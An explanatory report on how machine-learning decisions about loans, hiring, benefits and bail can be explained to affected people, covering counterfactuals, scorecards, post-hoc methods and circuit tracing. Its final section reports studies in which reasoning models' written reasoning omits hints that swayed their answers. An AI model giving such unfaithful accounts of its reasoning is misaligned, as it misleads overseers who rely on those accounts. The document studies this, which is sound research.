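# Explaining Machine-Learning Decisions to the People They Affect, and the Turn to Risk Assessment

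## What does a machine-learning system decide about a person, and what could an explanation do?

Machine learning is a way of building a computer program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Banks, employers, public agencies and courts use these programs to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or release from custody. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, sums up the method as "data-driven predictions". A computer searches past cases for facts that tend to go with some outcome, such as an unpaid loan. The patterns it finds form the model, which then predicts the outcome in new cases.

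The affected person is the one the decision is about, such as a loan applicant or a defendant. The decision-maker is the institution that uses the system and is responsible for the result. Affected people often want to know why a decision went against them, but the decision-maker may be unable to tell them because the model is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. A model may be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because it is too complex, or both. Computer scientists have developed ways to compute an explanation after a decision is made, and legislators in Europe and elsewhere have passed laws that require explanations. Some critics would rather put the effort into checking what a system does overall. How much an explanation helps depends on what it is for.

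Lending is a common use of machine learning to make decisions about people. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 54 per cent of firms reported using AI to model credit risk, at least in a pilot.

### From recorded facts to a letter of refusal

An invented lender wants to know whether each applicant will repay, which nobody can observe on the day she applies. The lender therefore uses features, which are recorded facts about a person that the model takes as input. It records three, each a yes or a no: a late payment in the past (L), high debt (D) and short employment in her present job (S). Real lenders use similar features. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) lists prior credit performance, current indebtedness and time with the current employer among the common predictors. It is a chapter, with text from 2007, of the manual that the FDIC, the US deposit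 insurer, wrote for its bank examiners.

To build the model, the lender needs past loans with known outcomes. The FDIC describes a normal sample as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Banks choose different definitions of "bad", though 90 days late is a usual threshold for ordinary borrowers. The rejected applicants never got a loan, so the modeller has to make assumptions about how they would have behaved with one.

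The invented lender's finished model fits in a table:

| Recorded facts | Predicted risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 5% | Approve |
| L | 15% | Approve |
| D | 10% | Approve |
| S | 7% | Approve |
| L and D | 35% | Refuse |
| L and S | 18% | Approve |
| D and S | 14% | Approve |
| L, D and S | 40% | Refuse |

Each percentage is a risk score, a prediction of how likely a person is to do or suffer something. In this case, it is how likely the applicant is to default. The threshold is the score at which the decision changes, and this lender refuses anyone above 20 per cent. The applicant with all three marks scores 40 per cent, so she gets a letter saying that the lender has refused the loan.

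Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a notation for this path. Lightly adapted, the lender refuses when

p̂(x̃) > τ

where τ is the threshold, x̃ stands for the features as the lender recorded them, and p̂ is the model's estimate of the risk. The marks over the letters matter. The recorded features x̃ may differ from the true ones, x, and the estimate p̂ may differ from the true rate of default, p, among people with those features. A refusal can therefore go wrong through a false record or through a bad estimate.

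It can also go wrong when both are perfect. If the 40 per cent estimate is exactly right, 60 of every 100 applicants with all three marks would have repaid, but the lender refuses all 100. Freiesleben and colleagues call these refusals "epistemically correct", because they follow from the features and the risk of error the lender has chosen to accept. For the 60, they are still "normatively incorrect", because the lender's principle was to lend to people who will repay.

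A record can be false even when no one has lied. The FDIC notes that when a bank fails to report a customer's credit limit, a scoring model may use her highest past balance instead, which can make her look closer to her limit than she is. She could then get an entry for high debt without having borrowed any more.

Managers choose the 20 per cent threshold, which the data do not determine. They weigh the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of extra bad loans, and they may change the threshold when their strategy changes. If it were 40 per cent, the same applicant would get her loan with the same record and score.

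The risks in the table also do not simply add up. A late payment alone raises the risk from 5 to 15 per cent and high debt alone raises it to 10, but the two together raise it to 35. There is no obvious way to say how much of the applicant's 40 per cent is due to the late payment, and methods that compute such shares have to adopt some rule for dividing it. Still, anyone can see all eight rows, which makes this an interpretable model, one simple enough for a trained person to follow its whole calculation. Many models in use are too complex to follow in this way.

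### Where a human may step in

People choose the features, define a bad loan and set the threshold before anyone applies. But an applicant usually wants to know whether a person looked at her own case.

Some banks refer applicants whose scores fall within a certain band to a member of staff. If the invented lender did this for scores from 15 to 25 per cent, an officer would review applicants with only a late payment and those with both a late payment and short employment. The officer would not see the applicant at 40 per cent. In other institutions, an employee makes every decision with the system's assessment available, which Zuiderveen Borgesius calls partly automatic. Full automation seems to have been rare in British finance when the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) came out. According to The Stack, a technology news site that reported on the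 survey, 2 per cent of uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions, and a further 55 per cent involved some degree of automated decision-making. These shares may well have changed since.

Having a person approve a system's decision is less of a safeguard than it sounds. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that staff may "rubber stamp" what the computer recommends because they lack time or skill, or because following it shields them from blame. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman 2026) collects experiments that show both this over-reliance and the opposite tendency to disregard good advice. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. People without help were right 55.5 per cent of the time, while people advised by a system that was itself right 86 per cent of the time were right 53.9 per cent of the time. When the system disagreed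 with them, they kept their first answer 72 per cent of the time. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters evaluated job candidates, and those with the more accurate tool did worse than those with the less accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. Neither experiment involved loan officers, so the numbers do not carry over to lending, though the two tendencies plausibly do.

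The applicant would need to know how the officer treated the score as well as how the model produced it. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a person may use a good prediction badly or make up for a poor one.

### What an explanation is for

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, looked at explanation from the affected person's side and distinguished three purposes: understanding a decision, contesting it, and altering the next one. Moral philosophers press a fourth, which is that giving an explanation treats the person as someone owed reasons. One might hope that a single well-chosen sentence could do all of this. Suppose the lender considers adding one of these two to its letter:

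> If your debt had not been high, we would have approved your loan.

> If you had had no late payment, we would have approved your loan.

Both are counterfactual explanations, that is, statements of which changed facts would have produced a different decision. Both are true. Without the high debt she scores 18 per cent, and without the late payment 14. (The matching sentence about her job would be false, since longer employment only brings her down to 35.)

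One use of an explanation is recourse, meaning steps a person can take to get a better decision next time, accepting that this one was correct. The sentence about debt is useful for this because she can pay the debt down, and if nothing else changes, her next application will succeed. The sentence about late payments doesn't help her, because she can't go back and pay on time.

Now suppose that the late payment was someone else's and a clerk entered it in her file by mistake. She then has grounds for contestation, which means challenging a decision as wrong in order to overturn it. The late-payment sentence identifies the entry she should dispute, and correcting it brings her to 14 per cent and an approval. If she acted on the debt sentence instead, she would spend months repaying money when the lender should have reversed its decision. If the false entry were the one about her job, correcting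 it would leave her at 35 per cent and still refused. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore count a wrong feature value as grounds for reversal only if correcting it would change the decision.

Huang and Grote conclude that we cannot expect one counterfactual to serve both recourse and contestation. Their argument relies on cases of discrimination, where the features that give a person grounds for complaint, such as race or age, tend to be ones she cannot change, while recourse requires features she can. The conclusion looks slightly too strong for factual errors. If the debt entry had been the false one, the sentence about debt would have served both purposes, but only by luck, because the lender does not know which entry is false when it chooses the sentence.

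The two purposes also depend on each other. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that long-range planning is rational only for people who are reasonably confident that they can get mistakes corrected. An applicant who suspects that her file lists other people's late payments has little reason to spend a year reducing her debt. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that, to challenge a decision, people need access to evidence, a forum to hear the case, clear standards and effective remedies as much as they need an explanation.

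To understand the decision, the applicant needs a different explanation again. The lender approves applicants with high debt alone, who score 10 per cent, but the debt sentence might well lead her to conclude that it turns them away. It would be more informative to tell her that a late payment and high debt together put an applicant over the limit, however long she has been in her job. That describes the pattern behind her refusal better than either counterfactual, though she would have to infer from it that removing one of the two would be enough.

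None of these sentences serves the fourth purpose. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model to rate its schoolteachers and used the ratings in deciding which of them to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain the results. Vredenburgh recounts how Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain. Advice on getting a better rating the next year would not have answered her question.

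Philosophers justify this demand in different ways. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What we informationally owe each other*, argue from autonomy that people can live by their own values only if they have information about what shapes their lives. Behrends, Basl and Grant, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, hold that decision-makers owe the people they judge duties of consideration, and that using automated systems sometimes violates those duties. On either view, an explanation matters even to an applicant who cannot improve her record or find a mistake in it.

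In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that such a person needs a normative explanation, which tells her why the outcome is right. A descriptive explanation tells her only how the system produced it. The lender might write, "We refuse when we expect more than one in five similar borrowers to default, because heavier losses would raise the price of credit for everyone else." She could then agree or disagree with the rule, but she still wouldn't know what to change or that someone else's late payment is in her file. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it and plan more than seeing how the algorithm works does. With this lender, that is true only if the justification addresses the facts of her case, which a defence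 of the general rule would not do.

Whether people have a right to any of this is disputed. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny it for most cases and most kinds of explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have moral reason to want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. That argument is strong when someone asks why a complex model links some combination of facts to default. It is much weaker when they ask why the cutoff is 20 per cent, because managers, not the model, set the cutoff and can explain their choice. Kolářová and Schmude make a similar point about the choice to use a machine-learning tool at all and the criteria it applies.

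### Two senses of risk assessment

"Risk assessment" can mean scoring people, as the lender does when it puts the applicant's risk at 40 per cent. It can also mean a system risk assessment, which is a study, made for managers or regulators, of the harm a decision system may do to people.

The FDIC's chapter covers the first kind and an older practice related to the second. It describes how banks score applicants, then tells examiners to check how each bank tests its model: whether someone independent of the design reviews it, whether the bank compares forecasts with outcomes, and whether late payment becomes more common as predicted risk rises. These checks are mainly meant to protect the bank from unexpected losses, although examiners also look for compliance with consumer lending law. A system risk assessment of the invented lender would apply the same scrutiny to harms to applicants, for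 example by checking whether the table overstates the risk for some group of them. The model could pass such a test even if one applicant's file contained a stranger's late payment.

When a lender scores applicants by predicted risk, it refuses an applicant because of how often other people with similar records defaulted, so that is what an explanation has to tell her. The findings of an assessment of the system itself go to managers or regulators instead of the applicant. Huang and Grote object that a shift to this kind of scrutiny leaves out the individual's own agency.

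## Why are these decisions hard to explain?

Most real applicants would find the model that judged them harder to follow than the invented lender's eight-row table. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of machine-learning systems to three sources. Owners keep the systems secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to read them, and calculation over many features does not match how people reason. Addressing one of these sources may not help with the others.

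### Secrecy, expertise and scale

An organization can keep secret that a system exists, as well as how it works. Selbst and Barocas (2018), who adapt Burrell's typology in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, note that consumers don't know about many of the scores companies compute about them, often because the scoring firms serve other businesses. The remedy is disclosure, which a legislature can require. For example, O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, describes an Idaho law that requires openness about the models and data behind pretrial risk assessment of defendants.

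Companies resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets, and also because they fear that people who know the rules will game them. In lending, this fear seems exaggerated, because someone who pays down her debt to satisfy the model also becomes a safer borrower. Selbst and Barocas doubt that "gaming" is the right word for behavior that serves the system's purpose. The fear is more reasonable where a feature is easy to fake.

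Even if a lender publishes everything, most applicants cannot read source code. A programmer might also learn little from it, because the program that trains a model can be short and general, and the decision about an applicant depends on numbers the program derived from past loans. An expert could study those numbers for an applicant, but the applicant would then have to trust the expert's conclusions. Better technical education would let more people study the numbers themselves.

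Experts cannot overcome the mismatch with human reasoning either. If the lender recorded 30 yes-or-no facts instead of three, its table would need 2³⁰ rows, a little over a billion. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can comprehend them. Under their test, which they take from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, a person understands a model if she can work out in her head what it would do with a given input. A model is also harder to understand when the effect of one fact depends on the others. In the lender's table, each additional mark raises the risk, so a reader can guess the direction of a change without looking it up. If short employment raised the risk for some applicants and lowered it for others, even eight rows would be harder to keep in mind.

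Disclosure and training do not make an inscrutable model understandable. A lender can instead use a simpler model or compute a simplified account of the complex one. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), models that combine many decision trees now dominate credit benchmarks, and institutions are unwilling to give up that advantage by switching to simpler formulas. But the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that interpretable models are always less accurate, as Peters (2022) notes in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*.

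### A simple rule that nobody can justify

Now suppose that the lender stops recording short employment and instead records whether the applicant filled in the form after midnight. The table still has eight rows, and she can still use it to see exactly how the model reached her refusal. But nobody can tell her why people who apply after midnight should default more often, even if they did in past loans. Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers using the fruit a person eats at breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them.

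Simplifying the model does not help here, since the rule is already simple. Some critics want models to rely on causes instead of correlations, but Selbst and Barocas reply that the causes of human behaviour can be just as surprising. The lender could ban features with no evident link to repayment, but it would lose whatever accuracy they add. Selbst and Barocas would rather have developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. With that record, a court could ask why the lender kept the midnight feature, but it might still not learn why the feature works. Muralidharan and Savulescu's proposed standard, that people should be able to understand why a decision is correct, is therefore so demanding that a lender could publish its whole table and still not meet it.

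### From one table to a working system

Even with the three original features, interactions complicate the lender's letter. If the effects of a late payment and high debt simply added up, an applicant with both would score 20 per cent instead of 35, and the lender would approve her. A letter that listed "late payment" and "high debt" as two reasons would leave out the combination that got her refused. Thirty features allow 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, any of which might interact. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) cites research suggesting that short-term memory limits people to three or four relationships at a time.

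Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose nearly every applicant with high debt also has an overdraft. A model that used debt and a model that used the overdraft would refuse almost the same people with about the same accuracy, though they could disagree about a particular person. The lender's past loans would give it little reason to prefer either model. Yet a refused applicant would be told that the reason was her debt under one model and her overdraft under the other, and she could not tell from either explanation which of the two makes people default.

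If the lender buys a credit score from another company, the explanation is split between two institutions. The lender can tell the applicant that her score was too low, but only the seller knows how her records produced the score, and the seller may not know how the lender used it. Public agencies are often in the lender's position. Zerilli and colleagues write that many, perhaps most, public-sector AI systems come from software firms, usually through routine purchases that need no minister's approval. Even the seller may have nobody left who understands the whole system, because engineers come and go during a long development.

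Models also change, so an explanation that was correct when given may be wrong by the time the person acts on it. Suppose the applicant with all three marks pays off her debt, which according to the table should take her from 40 per cent to 18. Meanwhile, the lender has re-estimated the table from newer loans, and a late payment with short employment now scores 21.

An institution that uses another company's language model can change how it treats people just by upgrading to the current version, even if its own criteria stay the same. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of 14 language models as résumé screeners, with more than 24,000 paired job postings per model. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Its 2024 successor favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and the audit found no gap in the 2026 model.

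### Language models that read and write

In 2018 Selbst and Barocas could assume that models in fields such as credit mostly used features that experts had defined by hand, like length of employment. An employer that gives a whole résumé to a language model has no such list of features. Any word might affect the result, and the employer would have to run an experiment or trace the model's internal computation to find out which words did.

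In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 public résumés and made twelve versions of each, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnic group. Five language models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent.

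That result did not show which words were responsible, because the male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns as well as in descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate these effects, the researchers varied the name, title and pronouns independently of the descriptions in 300 résumés. They tested four models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three models in the recruiter role and one in the expert role.

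A single applicant could not have discovered any of this, since the estimates for one résumé could differ in either direction. The models' short rationales would not have helped her much, because changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely made a detectable difference to the measured wording, though in several cases it changed the salary. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are old, so the gap may be a different size in current models, but its source is probably still hard to find.

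Institutions also use language models to explain decisions made by other systems. In benefits, the other system may be a transparent set of published rules, but the explanation can still go wrong. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States with assets above the $100,000 limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact bars the family. A language model correctly explained that the family's assets were too high. If the family reduced them and applied again, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

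In the lender's case, a late payment and high debt lead to a refusal only in combination, so removing either one gets the applicant her loan. In the housing case, each fact is enough for a refusal on its own, so removing one doesn't help. Arunkumar proves that when several reasons are each enough for a refusal, acting on one can help only if that reason shares a feature with all the others.

Arunkumar then tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, three of them for US benefits. In cases with several reasons for refusal, some explanations gave at least one reason completely and correctly, but with 37 per cent of these, a person who corrected the facts cited would still have been refused. The strongest commercial models did much better. In 92 to 99 per cent of such cases, they cited facts that could reverse the decision if corrected. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal also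 helped all the openly available models that had room to improve.

In credit, the language model usually has no list of rules to consult. Lenders compute a feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the score, and some researchers propose having a language model turn those shares into prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that a fluent account with no basis in those shares may persuade people more than the correct one. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compares language models that received a ranking of the features with ones that had to infer it. It concludes that language models are better suited to describing a ranking that someone can check than to replacing the methods that produce it.

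### Are human decision-makers any clearer?

An applicant refused by a loan officer might know no more about why than one refused by a machine. Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold machines to a standard of transparency that people do not meet. A loan officer can give reasons, but they may not be the ones that led to her decision. A researcher quoted by Zerilli and colleagues thinks that much depends on the first few seconds and on how much the officer likes the applicant. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, however the judge reached it.

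Experimental evidence supports this. In a study Peters describes, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society, think people object particularly to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

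Zerilli and colleagues still favour a right to an explanation, but they object to demands for a system's inner workings. They would tell the applicant which factors counted and how heavily, roughly as a conscientious officer would. They would probably accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Their proposal seems reasonable for a model that adds its factors together. But the lender's table has no single weight for a late payment, so even this modest explanation would mislead some applicants.

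Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that people sometimes need to know a system's inner workings. Their example is the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Saying that the plane's stability system "believed" the aircraft was climbing leaves out the design fault, which was heavy reliance on one sensor that could fail. A milder case in lending is the FDIC's example of a scoring model that substitutes a customer's highest past balance when her credit limit is missing. A list of weighted factors would show high debt but not the substitution. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that because people design algorithms and can change them, they bear more responsibility for how algorithms work than for how an officer's brain works.

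They also argue that some systems have no "reasons" that anyone can state. Their example is an image classifier that relies on an uninterpretable combination of pixel values. This matters more for a language model processing a résumé than for a credit model with named features.

According to Peters, people who explain a decision often then try to act consistently with the reason they gave. A loan officer who tells one applicant that short employment does not matter is under some pressure to ignore it in the next case, whereas a computed explanation has no such effect on the model. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes people more transparent, and the lender's managers could commit to the model's stated reason by adopting it as policy. Peters also reports Jocelyn Maclure's reply that institutions have norms and checks that can correct the failings of individual human decision-makers.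 Zerilli and colleagues think appeals correct these failings less than people suppose, but they grant that committee members have to justify their views to one another.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this settles whether both should meet the same standard of transparency. Hill argues that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, while machine-learning systems differ from one another and change quickly, so they may discriminate in new and better-hidden ways. Evidence from hiring gives this some support. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination by employers was widespread and had changed little over time. Among OpenAI's models, by contrast, the racial gap reversed within about a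 year. Auditors found this by comparing thousands of outcomes, without an explanation of any single decision.

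## How does explaining a decision differ from interpreting the model?

Comparing thousands of outcomes can reveal a racial gap, but it cannot show a refused applicant how a model reached her result. The lender could answer her by building an interpretable model, whose calculation serves as the explanation. It could also keep an opaque model and give her a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's output. Researchers have also begun to study the computation inside neural networks, the models behind today's language systems, which pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic.

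The applicant can check an interpretable model's arithmetic herself, but with a post-hoc explanation she has to trust the method that produced it. Research on how neural networks work internally produces findings for specialists, which she could use only if someone turned them into facts about her case.

### A scorecard the applicant can add up

The invented lender could rewrite its table as a scorecard that assigns points to each fact and bases the decision on the total. It would give four points for a late payment, two for high debt and one for short employment, and refuse anyone with six or more. The eight possible totals, from 0 to 7, rank the table's eight rows in order of risk, so the scorecard gives the same decisions as the table. The risks themselves are not additive, but the scorecard still works because the lender looks up the risk only after adding the points. However, a scorecard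 cannot represent a fact that counts against some applicants and in favour of others.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, had an algorithm build a scorecard from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. It predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within two years:

| Recorded fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 1 for every 10%, up to 15 |
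| Any past payment 30 or more days late | 9 |
| Eight or more open loans and credit lines | 1 |
| At least one real-estate loan | −1 |
| Aged 52 or over | −2 |

| Total points | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 2.8% |
| 10–14 | 14.0% |
| 15–17 | 26.8% |
| 18–19 | 37.1% |
| 20 | 48.9% |
| 21–24 | 53.4% |
| 25 or more | 90.0% |

Suppose a 40-year-old with one late payment, five credit lines and no mortgage is using 80 per cent of her limit. She has 17 points, and a lender with a 20 per cent threshold would refuse her. She can work out that using 50 per cent of her limit would bring her down to 14 points and get her approved. If the late payment isn't hers, she can see that removing it would leave her with 8 points. The lender doesn't have to guess which of these she needs to know, whereas it does when it picks a single sentence for its letter.

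The points look as though a committee chose them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the general form of the problem that an algorithm solves instead. It looks for the model that minimises

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of terms it uses

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, a further term has to improve accuracy by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The search is hard, since ten candidate facts with whole-number points from −10 to 10 allow nearly 17 trillion scorecards. Chi and Birbil replace the simple count of errors with one that weighs the two kinds of mistake differently. At a threshold of 20 per cent, catching one borrower who would default offsets wrongly refusing four who would repay.

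A model that experts call interpretable may still be unclear to the people affected by its decisions, though a scorecard with five entries is unusually easy to explain. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test in public policy in which interpretable models had no inherent advantage in explainability.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

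Rudin argues that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of relying on explanations of opaque ones. One of her reasons concerns faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. An explanation that matched the opaque model in every respect would be the model itself, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and an applicant cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

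An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while naming the wrong inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The journalists could not determine from their model which inputs COMPAS used, which is a separate question from whether its scores are fair.

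This argument works best against explanations that try to summarise a whole model. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how closely such summaries match the model. For each of four common explanation methods, they added up the effects it attributed to the features and compared the sum with the model's predictions for new cases. The best method accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in those predictions and the worst for 54 per cent. A narrow statement about one decision can be more accurate. Anyone with access to the model can remove the applicant's high debt, run the model again and see whether she gets her loan. If she does, the statement about her debt is true, even if it leaves out a great deal.

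Rudin's practical objections don't depend on the philosophy of explanation. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if staff mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. At the same rate, about one in twenty of the five-entry scorecards would contain one. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot sensibly adjust for it.

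Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. Companies have little reason to follow either policy voluntarily, because they can charge for a secret score but would struggle to charge for a few published rules.

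### What does a simple model cost in accuracy?

How much the proposed ban would change depends on how often a simple model is as accurate as an opaque one. Rudin thinks this is common when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as loan files. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches.

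Rudin also gives a reason to expect this. As with debt and overdrafts, different models can fit the same past loans almost equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. A good simple model is therefore plausible, but not guaranteed for any particular lender.

Most tests measure accuracy by AUC, which for a lender is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A version of Chi and Birbil's scorecard that uses four facts scored 0.8413 on borrowers left out of its training data. Boosted trees, an opaque method that combines many small decision trees, scored 0.8388. But every model in the comparison received the same simplified data, with ages and loan counts already reduced to yes or no. This simplification suits a scorecard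 but removes detail that the trees might have used.

Other credit research does find that more complex models perform better. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which models that combine many others gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) treats it as well established that boosted trees outperform logistic regression, the traditional formula that weights each fact and adds the results.

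Some of that gap can be closed without giving up interpretability. On 13 real datasets, Selbæk and Hammer found an average AUC of 0.917 for opaque models and 0.883 for a simple weighted sum. A model that fitted a separate curve to each feature and added the results scored 0.900, which closes half the gap, and a reader can still inspect each curve. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions between features.

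Averages hide large differences between datasets. In a comparison in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression came close to boosted trees on one dataset, scoring 0.701 against 0.716 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. On another, it scored 0.476 against 0.942. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven interpretable methods for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking among them. They also cite Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, as strong evidence that curve-based models need not be less accurate. A lender that tries only one simple method may therefore conclude too soon that simple models sacrifice accuracy.

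The opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. Developers now pretrain general models for tables and apply them to new datasets without tuning. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of these models, ranks 41 methods on 98 datasets by Elo, the rating system from chess. The best pretrained model has 1,405 points, tuned boosted trees have 1,090 and a tuned linear model has 918. On the usual Elo scale, the pretrained model would beat the linear one on about 94 per cent of datasets. The ratings do not measure the size of its advantage, and the ranking includes no scorecards or curve-based models.

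All these comparisons use fixed datasets, which Rudin considers a mistake. While predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin and colleagues found that methods differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. They gained far more by reading their models, noticing errors in the records and correcting them, a benefit that comparisons on a fixed dataset cannot measure.

For tables of facts, then, interpretable models are probably slightly less accurate on average, though the loss is zero on some datasets and large on others. Even a small loss matters to people, because a lender with a less accurate model refuses more applicants who would have repaid or accepts more who won't. The evidence best supports Rudin's milder proposal, a reporting rule that would make each lender build both kinds of model and measure its own loss of accuracy.

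### Tracing the computation inside a language model

A language model performs billions of calculations for every word it writes. Its developers did not design the strategies those calculations carry out, so they have no scorecard to publish. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced some of these strategies in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

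The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, such as Texas. Such patterns are usually called features, but "internal features" avoids confusion with a lender's features, which are recorded facts about a person. They then worked out which internal features activate which others on the way from the question to the answer. They call such a pathway a circuit.

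When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal feature for Dallas being in Texas became active, and a connection from Texas led to Austin. That alone could have been a coincidence, so the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This intervention shows that the model was using Texas as an intermediate step.

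The researchers used the same method to study how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the columns and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the research.

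Other models besides Claude also do arithmetic in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other language models and found that they represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, somewhat like adding hours on a clock.

In March 2025, Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and some of what it showed may have been produced by the tools rather than the model. Understanding the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work. The tools may well have improved since then, but a résumé is much longer than those prompts.

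The work also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an applicant doesn't have and an employer renting a commercial model usually doesn't either. The applicant would most likely use it as evidence from an expert. In their résumé experiments, Keita and colleagues had to average over many versions to show that a name or a description shifted salary estimates. Tracing might one day show whether a name or a description shifted the estimate for a particular person.

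### Does a model's stated reasoning match what it did?

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a much easier way to learn how they reached a result. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested whether this reasoning is reliable by inserting six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and counting how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

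Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Young then used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning cited the hint as a basis for the answer.

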